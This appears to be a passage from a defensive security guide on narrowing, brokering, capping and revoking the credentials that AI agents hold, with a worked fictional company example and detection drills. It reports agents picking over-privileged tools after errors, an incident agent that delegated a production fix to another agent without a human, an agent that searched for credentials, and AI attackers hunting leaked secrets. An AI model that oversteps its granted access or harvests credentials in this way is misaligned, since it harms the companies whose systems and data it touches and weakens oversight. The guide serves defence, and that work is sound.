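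The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made agents much more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly after its login problem.

General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One method cut a Qwen model's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at these choices worked better, though Qwen3-8B still had a rate of 27%. Another benchmark, *FORTIS* (2026), found the same tendency across several model families with no attacker involved. When a request covered several items, some models used a tool with wide access even though they could have used a narrow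 tool several times.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in October. They tried instructing the models to use the least powerful tool and to retry before switching to a stronger one. They also tried labelling each tool with its privilege level. With both changes, Qwen3.5-397B's rate on the original measure fell from 38.4% to 2.9%.

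The original measure makes that look like a solution because it doesn't count an agent that tries all three ordinary tools once and then uses a powerful one. The table counts every scenario where the agent used a powerful tool at any point. All of these uses were avoidable, because each ordinary tool worked on the second attempt.

| Model | No guidance | Instruction | Instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
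| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Claude's rates are low partly because it often gave up. With no guidance, it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios, and in most of the others it tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors. The scenarios are also simulated, and stronger models have come out since, so the rates are a poor guide to how a particular company's agent will behave.

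The case for removing permissions doesn't depend on the exact rates, though. Removing a permission makes the unwanted action impossible with that token, whichever model the company uses next, while an instruction only makes it less likely. An instruction also gives no protection in the leaked-credential test, because a thief can use the token directly without going through the agent.

An incident at Anthropic shows how a model upgrade can change an agent's behaviour. Clinton describes an agent that helped staff respond to outages by reading logs, posting in Slack and drafting documents. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, saw that no human had arrived, and asked another agent over Slack to write the fix. A person reviewed the code before it went live, so no harm was done. Clinton advises limiting an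 agent's access and actions rather than relying on what today's model seems able to do.

### Splitting tokens and capping spending

If one token covers both a calendar and a mailbox, the team can replace it with two. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* also recommends separate identities for reading and writing. Splitting does very little if both tokens stay in the same file, because an attacker will take both. It helps when different agents hold them, or when the agent gets the more dangerous one only for the tasks that need it.

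An OAuth service can also issue tokens that work at only one server. According to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, the server refuses any request whose token wasn't meant for it. A token stolen from one server's logs is then useless at another. But the app has to get a separate token for each server, which many companies have found too cumbersome.

For tokens that can spend money, a spending cap is often the easiest fix. According to Maruccia, the three developers in Mexico normally paid about $180 a month, or $6 a day. A hard cap of $20 a day would have left room for busy days and limited their two-day loss to about $40 instead of $82,000.

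The team needs to check that the cap stops spending. A budget alert only sends a warning unless someone builds an automatic response to it, according to VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days*. That response may come late if it relies on delayed billing data. Some keys can't have a cap, including the one stolen from METR, which has since added spending alerts to its keys where it could. A cap also lets a thief stop the agent's work by using up the day's allowance, though for most companies that is much better than an unlimited bill.

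### Short lives and the refresh token

OpenAI advises companies to give agents short-lived credentials limited to a task and a service, rather than long-lived or shared ones. Expiry won't stop a thief who needs only nine seconds, but it makes old copies useless, including those in backups and old logs. The main drawback is that the agent will stop halfway through a task if renewal fails.

Mehta (2026) argues in *Even the Best AI Agents Leak Secrets. Prompt Injection Is Why* that short-lived tokens help little in practice, because a break-in that exposes the access token can also expose the refresh token. Mehta therefore wants to remove both from the agent's environment. Mehta co-founded Cequence, which sells a gateway for doing this.

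The objection holds for a thief who copies everything on the agent's machine, but many leaks expose less. An app sends its access token to every service it uses, but normally sends its refresh token only to the server that issues tokens. Careless logging at the calendar service could therefore expose the access token alone, and a one-hour life would then limit how long a thief could use it.

A short-lived access token helps against a thief who copies everything only if something also makes the stolen refresh token useless. One option is rotation, where the server replaces the refresh token each time the app uses it. If someone later presents an old one, the server can tell that two parties have copies and cancel the access. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that apps that can't keep a secret of their own must either rotate the refresh token or tie it to its sender. Moving both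 tokens to a broker, as Mehta suggests, is a more complete solution.

### Tying a token to a key or a network

Unlike a bearer token, a bound token works only for someone who can also prove they hold a private key. OAuth has two standard ways to bind a token.

In mutual TLS (RFC 8705), the app proves that it has its private key when it opens the encrypted connection. The server that issues the token records a fingerprint of the app's public key. When the app presents the token to a service, the service compares that fingerprint with the key used for the connection and refuses the request if they don't match.

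The other method, DPoP (RFC 9449), puts the proof in the request itself. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the steps:

1. The app asks for a token and signs the request with its private key.
2. The server issues a token tied to the matching public key.
3. For each later request, the app signs a new proof that covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique ID and a hash of the token.
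4. The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token.

Someone who finds only the token in a log can't produce the proof. DPoP also ties the refresh token to the key for apps with no secret of their own, which answers Mehta's objection if the thief has the tokens but not the key.

If the private key is in a file beside the token, the thief will copy both. The key should be in hardware or another protected store that signs requests without revealing it. An attacker who can run code inside the app can still get requests signed. They can also create proofs with future dates and use them elsewhere later, unless the server requires each proof to include an unpredictable value it has just supplied. Binding a token to a key therefore protects much better against a leaked log than against an attacker who has taken over the agent.

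A company can't add binding to a service that accepts only bearer tokens. DPoP became a standard in September 2023, and the social network Bluesky requires it for every authorised request, according to WorkOS, but a team will have to check whether each service supports it. Some services that don't support DPoP let customers restrict a key to certain network addresses. This stops a thief at another address from using the key, but it also breaks the agent whenever the agent's address changes.

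### How a credential broker works

With a broker, the agent can use a credential without ever holding it. Anthropic recommends this design in its guidance on deploying agents securely. For the calendar assistant, it could work like this:

1. The model decides to look up Tuesday's events, and the harness sends a request that contains no Google token.
2. The request goes to the broker, which runs outside the agent's environment.
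3. The broker checks the request against a list of what this agent may do. Reading events is on the list, and deleting a calendar isn't.
4. The broker gets the real token from its own store, attaches it, records the request in a log and sends it to Google.
5. Google checks the token and returns the events.
6. The broker passes the events to the agent. The token never enters the model's context or the agent's files.

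There are two common ways to keep a credential out of the agent's environment. The company can write a tool, such as "read events", that runs outside that environment and makes the request itself. Or it can route the agent's ordinary web traffic through a proxy that adds the credential, which saves writing a tool for every service. But that traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it first, and someone has to install and maintain a certificate that makes the agent's machine trust the proxy. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and connect directly. Their requests fail because they lack the credential, which is safe but can take a developer a long time to diagnose.

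Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a broker of this kind. Clinton explains that Anthropic follows the same rule throughout, which is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential "worth stealing". In Cowork's remote sessions, the agent runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's infrastructure. When it uses a connector, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real token. All other traffic leaving the sandbox also goes through a proxy and can reach only approved destinations. These measures don't cover the files on the user's own computer that the desktop app can let the agent access, and one of those files may contain a key.

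The agent also needs a way to identify itself to the broker. If it uses a token for this, that token belongs on the list of credentials. Mehta points out that a thief can't use such a token directly with the service behind the gateway. But the thief might still be able to send requests through the gateway, unless the gateway rejects requests from unfamiliar places.

A broker is also an attractive target because it holds many credentials. Anthropic's guidance names LiteLLM as a tool that can act as a broker, and attackers compromised LiteLLM in March 2026. Some brokers give the agent short-lived tokens instead of attaching a hidden one. OpenAI warns that if this kind of broker is shut off, the tokens it has already issued keep working until they expire or someone revokes them.

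### A test of one broker

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports a test of Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by the researchers' own company. They ran two experiments in its sandbox on 27 September 2026, one with access only to FRED, a source of economic data, and the other with access only to GitHub.

Code in the sandbox searched for the credential in its environment variables, in 12 places where programs often store credentials, and in the headers of its own requests. It contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, to test whether the vault would attach the credential to a request for the wrong site. It also tried to get credentials from the addresses cloud providers use to supply them to their machines.

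All 16 security checks had the expected result. The code found no credentials, and none reached the wrong sites. A signed-in request to GitHub worked even though the code had no token. Without that success, the other results would have meant little, because a sandbox with no internet connection would also have leaked nothing.

The request to FRED failed because the vault sent the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. The researchers scored security separately from whether a connection worked, so this failure doesn't affect the 16 out of 16 result. It shows that someone has to configure and test a broker for each service.

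The researchers also rated eight threats before and after using the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and for indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12. An over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault hides a token without changing what it permits. This is a good reason to narrow a token's permissions before putting it in a broker.

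The researchers used their own judgement to rate their employer's product, and 16 checks with two services are a small sample. They didn't test whether an approved site could redirect a request and its credential elsewhere, or whether an attacker could capture a token during renewal. The results are reasonable evidence that the basic design works, but a company with valuable credentials should run its own tests.

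### Approval at the affected service

Some actions are dangerous even when the token is narrow and a well-built broker holds it. The service can require a person's approval for these actions. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should enforce the payment limit and the code repository should block unsafe changes. These checks then apply to a thief using the token as well as to the agent.

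Reviewing permission requests takes attention, which runs out quickly. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a company whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything will probably approve a bad request too. It is better to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, and to show the approver what will change and where any data will go.

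The approver also needs a login that the agent can't reach. If an agent uses the finance director's account and the director approves payments from that account, someone who steals the agent's token can request a payment and approve it. Requiring approval doesn't protect data that the token can read without approval.

### When the service offers no narrower token

Sometimes the permission that the team wants to remove comes bundled with one the agent needs. There are still several things to try:

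- **Narrow the account.** On GitHub, for example, a separate account with access to one repository makes even a classic token far less dangerous.
- **Filter requests in a broker.** The broker can forward reads and refuse deletions. Someone who breaks into the broker will still have the full token.
- **Limit what is behind the token.** The team can move the agent's data to a separate project, or keep backups in an account that the token can't touch.
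- **Take the job away from the agent.** If it comes up twice a year, a person can do it.

It's also worth asking the provider for a narrower permission, though the team shouldn't leave a dangerous token in place while it waits.

### Recording an accepted risk

If the damage an attacker could still do is tolerable, or the agent's work is worth the risk, the company can accept it. Clinton stresses that only people with the authority to accept the risk should make this decision. That usually rules out the developer who built the agent, who has an obvious reason to say yes. The team should list problems that nobody has got round to fixing separately from the risks the company has accepted.

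The record can be short. This one is for an invented agent that reads code to keep a company's documentation up to date:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone who steals the token can change code in 12 repositories |
| Why it remains | The agent connects as an OAuth app, and GitHub offers those no read-only access to code |
| Worst damage | A malicious change reaches customers |
| What limits it | GitHub blocks changes to the live code until a second person approves them |
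| Accepted by | The head of engineering, on 1 December 2026 |
| Review | On 1 March 2027, or sooner if the agent gets new access or GitHub offers a narrower permission |

Clinton warns that a risk register reviewed every quarter can't keep up with systems that change faster than that. So the events in the last row matter more than the date, and someone must be responsible for noticing them. If the review date passes and nobody is willing to accept the risk again, the company should revoke the token.

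## A complete example: five credentials before and after the test

This example uses a fictional company, with invented figures for its records, spending and response times. The scope names and the services' limits are real.

The company has 30 employees and sells stock-control software to shops. Its agent reads each new support ticket, looks up the customer, tries to reproduce the fault in staging and proposes a fix to the code. It uses Slack to ask the support team questions. The company tested this agent first because customers write the tickets.

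### The first list

The team found five credentials in the agent's settings, none with an expiry date. The company had no alarm for misuse and would most likely have learned of a theft from the model bill, which the finance manager read every two weeks. The team therefore allowed 14 days to detect a theft and one day to revoke the credential.

| Credential | Permission | Worst harm | Exposure window | Remedy |
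|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub classic token with the `repo` scope | Read and change code in 40 repositories | Theft or sabotage of all the company's code | 15 days | Fewer repositories, and approval before code goes live |
| Refresh token for the customer database | Read all 20,000 customer records | Theft of every record | 15 days, though an export takes minutes | Access only to customers with open tickets |
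| AWS access key for staging | Full control of staging | Loss of staging, theft of its data and a large bill for servers | 15 days | Delete it and run tests another way |
| Slack bot token | Read 12 channels and post in any public one | A convincing false message from a colleague | 15 days | Fewer scopes and a shorter life |
| Model API key | Call any model, with no limit set by the company | A $75,000 bill | 15 days | A cap of $200 a day |

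The documentation supports these windows. According to AWS, access keys don't expire, and according to Slack's *Using token rotation*, neither does an app's access token unless the developer turns rotation on. GitHub removes personal access tokens left unused for a year, but this agent used its token every day.

AWS's *Security control recommendations for managing identity and access* advises replacing long-term access keys at least every 90 days. That is sensible, but it wouldn't change this estimate, because a thief could still have the full 15 days.

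The GitHub token allowed more than "write access to code". According to GitHub, the `repo` scope also covers collaborators and webhooks. The lead developer had created the token and was an administrator of all 40 repositories, so a thief could have invited their own account as a collaborator and kept their access after the company revoked the token.

The Slack token had two scopes that the agent didn't need. The *chat:write.public* scope lets an app post in channels it hasn't joined, and *chat:write.customize* lets it choose the name and picture on its messages. With both, a thief could have posted a link in the finance channel under the managing director's name and photo. Slack would still have labelled the message as coming from an app, but a busy colleague could have missed the label.

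### The credential the list missed

All five credentials came from the agent's settings, so a developer searched the server where the agent runs. The developer printed the names of the environment variables and found `SLACK_APP_TOKEN`, which matched nothing on the list. It held an app-level token, which the agent used to keep a live connection to Slack and receive new messages immediately. The person who made the list had assumed that Slack needed only one token.

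According to Slack's *Tokens*, app-level tokens don't expire by default. A thief could have used this one to open another connection and receive messages from the agent's channels as people posted them. After a theft, the team would probably have replaced the bot token and left the app-level token working.

Slack can rotate app-level tokens too, but those created before a company turns rotation on keep working as before, so turning it on without deleting the old token would have left the risk in place. The team decided the agent didn't need the live connection. The agent now uses the bot token to check for messages every five minutes, and the team has deleted the app-level token.

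### The model key

The agent normally used about $60 of model calls a day, but its rate limits would have allowed about $5,000. Multiplying the daily rate by the exposure window gives the possible loss:

**$5,000 a day × (14 days to detect + 1 day to revoke) = $75,000**

The team chose a cap of $200 a day, with an alert when the agent reaches it. The team expects to notice a theft within a day, partly because a thief who reaches the cap also stops the agent from working.

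**$200 a day × (1 day to detect + 1 day to revoke) = $400**

The cap contributes more to this reduction than the faster detection, but neither would achieve it alone:

| | 15-day window | 2-day window |
|---|---|---|
| **$5,000 a day** | $75,000 | $10,000 |
| **$200 a day** | $3,000 | $400 |

If the company hasn't set a spending cap on a key, the provider may still have set one. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and no cap for customers with custom arrangements. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists caps from $100 to $200,000 a month.

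This company was on a $200,000 tier, so the $75,000 estimate stands. On a $1,000 tier, the thief could have spent at most $1,000, or $2,000 if the 15 days included the end of a month. A low tier isn't reliable protection for a young company, though, because Anthropic can move customers to a higher one as they use the service.

Setting a daily cap took more work than the team expected. The hard limits in OpenAI's *Spend limits* are monthly, and so are the limits Anthropic lets organisations set. A budget of $200 a day comes to $6,000 over 30 days, which a thief spending $5,000 a day would use up in under 29 hours. With only a monthly limit, the loss over two days would be $6,000 instead of $400.

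The company therefore put a gateway between the agent and the model provider. The gateway holds the provider's key, and the agent gets a separate key with a daily limit. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account, has daily limits that reset at midnight UTC, according to its *CreateKeysLimitReset*. A company can also run its own gateway with LiteLLM, whose daily budgets reset at midnight in a time zone the company chooses, according to LiteLLM's *Budget Reset Times and Timezones*.

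The allowance resets at midnight, and a 48-hour window that starts at noon includes parts of three dates, so a thief could spend three daily allowances instead of two, for a total of $600. The team recorded that figure.

A cap can also fail without anyone noticing. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, a gateway with no database connected keeps serving requests after spending exceeds the budget, and gives only one warning, at startup. The team tested its own gateway by lowering the cap to $1 and checking that it soon refused requests. They also set a hard limit of $6,000 a month with the provider in case the gateway fails.

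### Customer records

Faster detection hardly helps with the customer database, because a thief can export all 20,000 records in minutes.

The team instead created a filtered view of the database that contains only customers with an open ticket. It then revoked the old refresh token and issued one that works only for this view. The company has about 300 open tickets at a time:

**(20,000 − 300) ÷ 20,000 = 98.5% fewer records**

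That reduction applies to a single export. A thief who keeps the token can also read the records of customers who open new tickets, about 40 a day. Over 15 days, they could read 300 + (40 × 15) = 900 records. This assumes that every ticket comes from a different customer, so the true number would probably be lower.

| | 15-day window | 2-day window |
|---|---|---|
| **All customers** | 20,000 | 20,000 |
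| **Open tickets only** | Up to 900 | Up to 380 |

Faster detection is worthwhile now that the token gives access to fewer records. The company still has no alarm for this database, so its record uses 900.

The staging key could read 18,000 customer records that a developer had copied into staging in August to investigate a fault. The copy hadn't added to the original estimate, because the same customers were already among the 20,000. But if it had stayed, a thief with all the agent's credentials could still have taken 18,000 records after the team narrowed the database token. The team deleted the copy and its backups, and filled staging with made-up customers.

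### How a code change could reach production

None of the credentials on the list gives direct access to production. AWS doesn't accept the GitHub token, and the staging key works only in staging. But whenever someone changes the main branch of the code for the company's main product, GitHub runs a workflow, an automated job that installs the new version in production. The workflow gets a temporary AWS token for a deployment role that only the company's GitHub workflows can use.

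A thief with the agent's GitHub token could have changed the code and let the workflow deploy it, taking control of the live product. The attack needs both the token, to change the code, and the role, to reach production, but the thief has to steal only the token.

The existing job deploys whatever code is on the main branch, so the thief doesn't need to edit it. The thief is therefore not stopped by the agent's token lacking GitHub's `workflow` scope, which a user normally needs to edit these jobs.

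Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a 2025 breach that followed a similar route. Malware in a software package stole a developer's GitHub token. Attackers used it to find a service account's credentials in the company's build system, then used those credentials to get temporary AWS access through a deployment role. That role could create other roles, so they gave themselves an administrator role. All this took less than 72 hours. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public. The company detected the attack after three days, much faster than the 14 days in this example, but still too late to prevent the damage.

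GitHub explains how AWS can check which workflow is asking for a role. The fictional company's rule was `repo:ORG/APP:*`, where `ORG` and `APP` stand for the names of the organisation and repository. The asterisk allowed workflows on any branch to use the production role. Protecting only the main branch would therefore have left a gap, because a thief could have created another branch and used a workflow that runs there. The team made three changes:

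1. GitHub now blocks changes to the main branch until one of two named developers approves them.
2. AWS gives the role only to workflows that match `repo:ORG/APP:environment:production`.
3. GitHub lets only the main branch deploy to the environment called `production`.

The second change depends on the third, because otherwise a workflow on an unprotected branch could use the production environment and still get the role.

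For repositories created after 15 July 2026, GitHub adds numeric IDs to the names, so a rule copied from an older example won't match. The deployment then fails, which is inconvenient but safe.

The team also removed the deployment role's permission to create other roles, as Google Cloud recommends. If a malicious change gets through, it can still damage the product, but the attacker will find it harder to take over the rest of the AWS account.

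### Replacing the other tokens

The agent now has its own GitHub account, which can't approve changes to the main branch. Its fine-grained token works on the six repositories where the agent had proposed nearly all its fixes. The token has write access to `contents` and `pull_requests`, so the agent can change code on its own branches and propose changes for others to review by opening pull requests. OpenAI sets a similar limit in its example of a coding agent, which can open a draft pull request but can't put code into production.

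The agent also needs to know whether its tests passed. Fine-grained tokens can't yet use GitHub's Checks API, one of the usual ways to find out, so the team added read access to `actions`, which covers workflow results. The team didn't grant `administration`, `secrets`, `environments` or `workflows`.

Before deleting the classic token, the team checked whether anyone had used it to create deploy keys, which are SSH keys for a single repository. GitHub deletes those keys along with the token, so a server that relied on one would have lost access to its code.

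The new token expires after 30 days, which doesn't shorten the 15-day window. For long-lived integrations like this one, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, whose tokens expire after one hour. The company has postponed the switch until it can store the App's private key where the agent can't read it.

The staging key was easier to deal with. AWS recommends temporary credentials for software and suggests getting them through the same kind of GitHub connection the company already used for production. The agent's tests now run in a GitHub workflow with a separate role for staging, so the team deleted the key. A thief with the agent's GitHub token could still run code in staging by pushing a branch. The team accepted this because staging contains only made-up customers and the role can't start new servers.

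For Slack, the team removed the two unnecessary scopes and took the app out of every channel except #support. It then revoked the old token, reinstalled the app and turned on token rotation, so access tokens now expire after 12 hours. A thief could still renew one with the refresh token and client secret, which are both on the agent's server.

Rotation still helps, because Slack allows each refresh token to be used only once. If the agent renews first, the thief's copy stops working. If the thief renews first, the agent's next renewal fails, and the agent loses access within 12 hours. If revoking everything then takes a day, the thief has access for about a day and a half. This estimate assumes that someone treats the failure as a possible theft and doesn't just restart the agent.

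### The finished record

The company's record has three parts: the table below, a list of what the agent can no longer do, and the owner's decision.

| Credential | Permission now | Worst harm that remains | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub fine-grained token | Change code on unprotected branches and open pull requests in six repositories | Theft of that code, or a malicious change that a reviewer approves | 15 days |
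| Database refresh token | Read customers with open tickets | Theft of 300 records at once and up to 900 in total | 15 days |
| AWS staging key | None; deleted | None from the key | None |
| Slack bot token | Read and post in #support | False messages to the support team | About 1.5 days |
| Slack app-level token | None; deleted | None | None |
| Gateway key, in place of the model API key | Use $200 of model calls a day | A $600 bill | 2 days |

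The team also considered what harm a thief could do with all the remaining credentials. In the worst case it found, the thief opens a malicious pull request, then posts in #support as the agent, saying that customers urgently need the fix. A reviewer in a hurry might approve the pull request. The two reviewers have agreed to judge each change by its code, however urgent the request sounds, but this is a weaker safeguard than a technical limit.

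The changes also made the agent less useful:

- It can't propose fixes in the other 34 repositories.
- It can't look up a customer who has no open ticket, even to check whether a similar fault has happened before.
- It can't restart staging when a test leaves it broken, so a developer has to do that.
- It may take five minutes to notice a message in Slack, and can't answer outside #support.
- It stops work for the day if it reaches $200, which could happen after a bad software release.

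Losing access to customer history will probably cause the most complaints. If it does, the company could give the agent past tickets with the names removed, which would be much safer than restoring access to all 20,000 records.

### The decision

The head of engineering is responsible for both the agent and the product it could damage, and has the authority to accept this risk. Before signing, the head of engineering asked why the agent could see customers' phone numbers. Nobody had a reason, so the team removed them from the view. The signed decision reads:

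> The company accepts that someone who steals all of this agent's credentials could copy the code in six repositories, read up to 900 customer records, spend $600 and post false messages in #support. They could change the live product only if a reviewer approved the change. The agent saves the support team about 25 hours a week, which justifies this risk.
>
> The company does not accept the 15-day window for the database as permanent. The lead developer will add an alert for unusual reads by 15 January 2027 and replace the GitHub token with a GitHub App by 31 January.
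>
> This decision ends on 4 March 2027, or earlier if the agent gets a new credential, tool or repository. If nobody renews it, the lead developer will revoke the agent's credentials.
>
> Signed by the head of engineering, 4 December 2026

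## Drilling the response and repeating the test

The fictional company's 15-day exposure window was based on a guess that someone would take 14 days to notice a theft and one more to end it. A team can measure both times by staging a small theft. These measurements and the lists of credentials and permissions go out of date, so the team also has to decide when to repeat the test.

### How fast thieves use a leaked key

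Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes one of the ARTEX attacks that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. Five minutes after the attacker's agent began searching GitHub, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a store for secrets. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong API version, but it corrected them within about 28 seconds without human help.

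GitGuardian sponsored that article, which also describes an experiment by the company. According to the Russian news report *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (Antipov, 2026), the researchers connected a Claude Sonnet model to a version of ARTEX with no secret scanner and gave it a simulated GitHub repository containing nine fake secrets. They ran it 15 times with five different prompts, some of which asked only for a general security assessment.

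The agent started searching in nine of the 15 runs, after 6 to 13 seconds, and found eight of the nine secrets each time. It recovered one of them, an AWS key that the researchers had deleted right after publishing it, from the repository's history. The only secret it missed was in a commit that no longer belonged to any branch.

This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need a special tool to find secrets. It is weaker evidence about how fast a whole theft would be, because the agent started at the right repository and the model's restrictions kept it from using what it found.

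Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026) measured how long a key stays unnoticed. The company put live AWS keys in 75 throwaway private repositories, made each one public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours, and logged every use of the keys. The repositories went undiscovered for about six minutes.

Some owners leave leaked credentials working for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports on credentials from a snapshot of 224 million public repositories. Those that still worked in July 2026 had been exposed for a median of 784 days. The scan could count only credentials that nobody had revoked, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the typical owner responds. But it does show that a team can't rely on someone else to revoke its tokens. GitHub forwards many leaked tokens to the services that issued them, but doesn't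 require those services to revoke them.

All of these keys were public on GitHub, and an attacker may take much longer to find a key in an agent's private log. Still, these speeds are a good reason to keep assuming that nobody will step in to stop harm that takes only minutes.

### Planting canary tokens

A canary token is a decoy credential that raises an alarm when anyone uses it. It should give access to nothing of value, so colleagues have no reason to use it and few of its alarms will be false. Bourke and Grzelak, who call these decoys "honey tokens" in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, built a system at the software company Atlassian to deploy decoy AWS keys in large numbers.

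The best place for a decoy credential is beside the agent's real ones. The fictional company could put a decoy AWS key, under a believable name, in the settings file on the agent's server. A thief who copies the file also gets the decoy and may well try it. The team should use the decoy once itself to check that the alarm reaches a person and see how long it takes. It should also record the decoy somewhere the agent can't read, because a colleague who doesn't know about it may delete it or set off a false alarm by running a scanner that tests every key it finds.

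Sometimes the agent itself will set off the alarm. If the PocketOS agent had found a canary while looking for a token, the company would have learned that its agent searches for credentials, probably with much less damage.

Tracebit, which sells canaries, tested the idea against AI attackers in *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. The company ran a variant of ARTEX 59 times in a replica of an AWS environment that contained nine traps. The agents started with limited permissions and tried to gain more or reach protected data. They touched a canary in every run.

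| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |

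The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without the traps and in 11 of 59 runs with them. Ordinary canaries probably wouldn't have the same effect, because Tracebit designed its traps to mislead the agents as well as detect them. One trap was a fake security report that labelled genuinely vulnerable resources as decoys.

The more useful result for a drill is the gap of ten minutes or more between the typical first alarm and the typical first success. That is enough time for an automatic response, or for a person already at a desk to respond. A canary alarm is also easy to interpret because it points to a single identity. By comparison, in one real intrusion that Tracebit cites, an ARTEX agent left 240 log events to sort through.

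These agents explored widely, which gave them many chances to touch a decoy. A thief who already knows what a token gives access to may use it directly and never touch a decoy, so the team also needs alarms on the real credentials.

### Timing an alarm and a revocation

Someone tests those alarms by using a credential as a thief would. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends dedicated test credentials, a written scope and new credentials after each assessment. AWS also warns against running attacks on production agents, which might send real emails or change real data. This drill avoids that problem because a person makes one harmless request without involving the agent.

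1. Issue a second token of the same type as the agent's, with the same permissions or fewer.
2. Use it from somewhere the agent never runs, such as a laptop on a phone's connection, to read one harmless record. Note the time.
3. Note when the alarm appears and when somebody reads it.
4. Have that person revoke the token, using only the team's written instructions.
5. Keep repeating the harmless request until the service refuses it. The exposure window ends at the first refusal.

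Besides a strange location, an unusual sign-in method can be a warning sign. Datadog's *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* describes an alert for an agent that signs in with a client secret, when such agents normally use certificates or federated credentials. A company with this alert could trigger it by having a test agent sign in with a client secret.

Unlike a permission check, this drill has to surprise the person on call. One manager who can call off the response should know about it beforehand.

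Suppose the fictional company adds its planned alert to the customer database and runs the drill one evening in January. These times are invented:

| Event | Time | Since the "theft" |
|---|---|---|
| The tester uses the token | 18:00 | 0 |
| An alert appears in Slack | 18:06 | 6 min |
| The developer on call reads it | 20:50 | 2 h 50 min |
| The developer revokes the refresh token | 21:20 | 3 h 20 min |
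| The last access token stops working | 22:10 | 4 h 10 min |

A thief could read 300 records at once, plus those of customers who open new tickets, at 40 a day:

**300 + (40 × 4.17 hours ÷ 24) ≈ 307 records**

The earlier estimate was 900. Most of the four hours went by before anyone looked at Slack, so an alert that rings the developer's phone would help far more than a faster detector.

The drill imitates a clumsy thief. A thief who used the token slowly from the agent's own server might not trigger an alarm, much as METR's normal heavy use hid the theft of its key. The company should record a detection time of about four hours if the alarm works and 15 days if it doesn't, and keep 900 records as the worst case. If the drill doesn't trigger an alarm, the team has no measured detection time and has to keep using its guess.

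At least one drill should revoke a real token, because revoking a test token breaks nothing. *Credential Rotation Blast Radius* (McDaniel, 2026) lists what to check beforehand, including what uses the credential, where its copies are, who owns it and how to roll back the change. Most of this should already be in the inventory. If the change can't be rolled back, as with a revoked GitHub token, the team needs to know how to issue a replacement quickly.

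In a routine rotation, the team installs the new credential before revoking the old one, so the agent keeps working. After a theft, that order leaves the thief with access while the team tests the replacement. In the drill, the team should therefore practise revoking first, at a quiet hour, and record how long the agent is unable to work.

### Stopping the agent doesn't revoke its tokens

Someone who sees an agent misbehaving will probably shut it down, but a thief who has copied its token can keep using the token. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its credentials as separate operations, and wants response teams to be able to do both. Revoking the token may not stop work already under way. A cloud provider may finish a deletion it has already accepted, and another agent may continue a job that the first one gave it.

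Tokens can also keep working after the team revokes the credential that produced them. Many services check an access token's signature and expiry but don't check with the issuer whether it has been revoked, which is why the access token in the January drill worked for another 50 minutes. The agent may also have exchanged its credential for tokens at other services, and the team may have to revoke each of those separately.

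The drill needs to record both when the agent took its last action and when any service last accepted a request made with one of the agent's tokens. OpenAI recommends practising such responses before giving an agent broad autonomy, and suggests a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data as scenarios.

A company that can switch off its agent's connectors should also check whether the switch revokes the tokens behind them or only stops the agent from using them. Clinton describes a switch in Claude Cowork that disables connectors for every user at once, including in active sessions. Administrators can also remove access from one group or block changes through one connector, and Clinton advises planning for all three actions.

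OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue. That makes sense when an agent has misused one tool, but if an attacker has had access to the agent's machine, the team should revoke everything the attacker could have reached there.

### What should trigger a new test

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A new tool or connector | List its credentials, and look for harmful combinations with the old ones |
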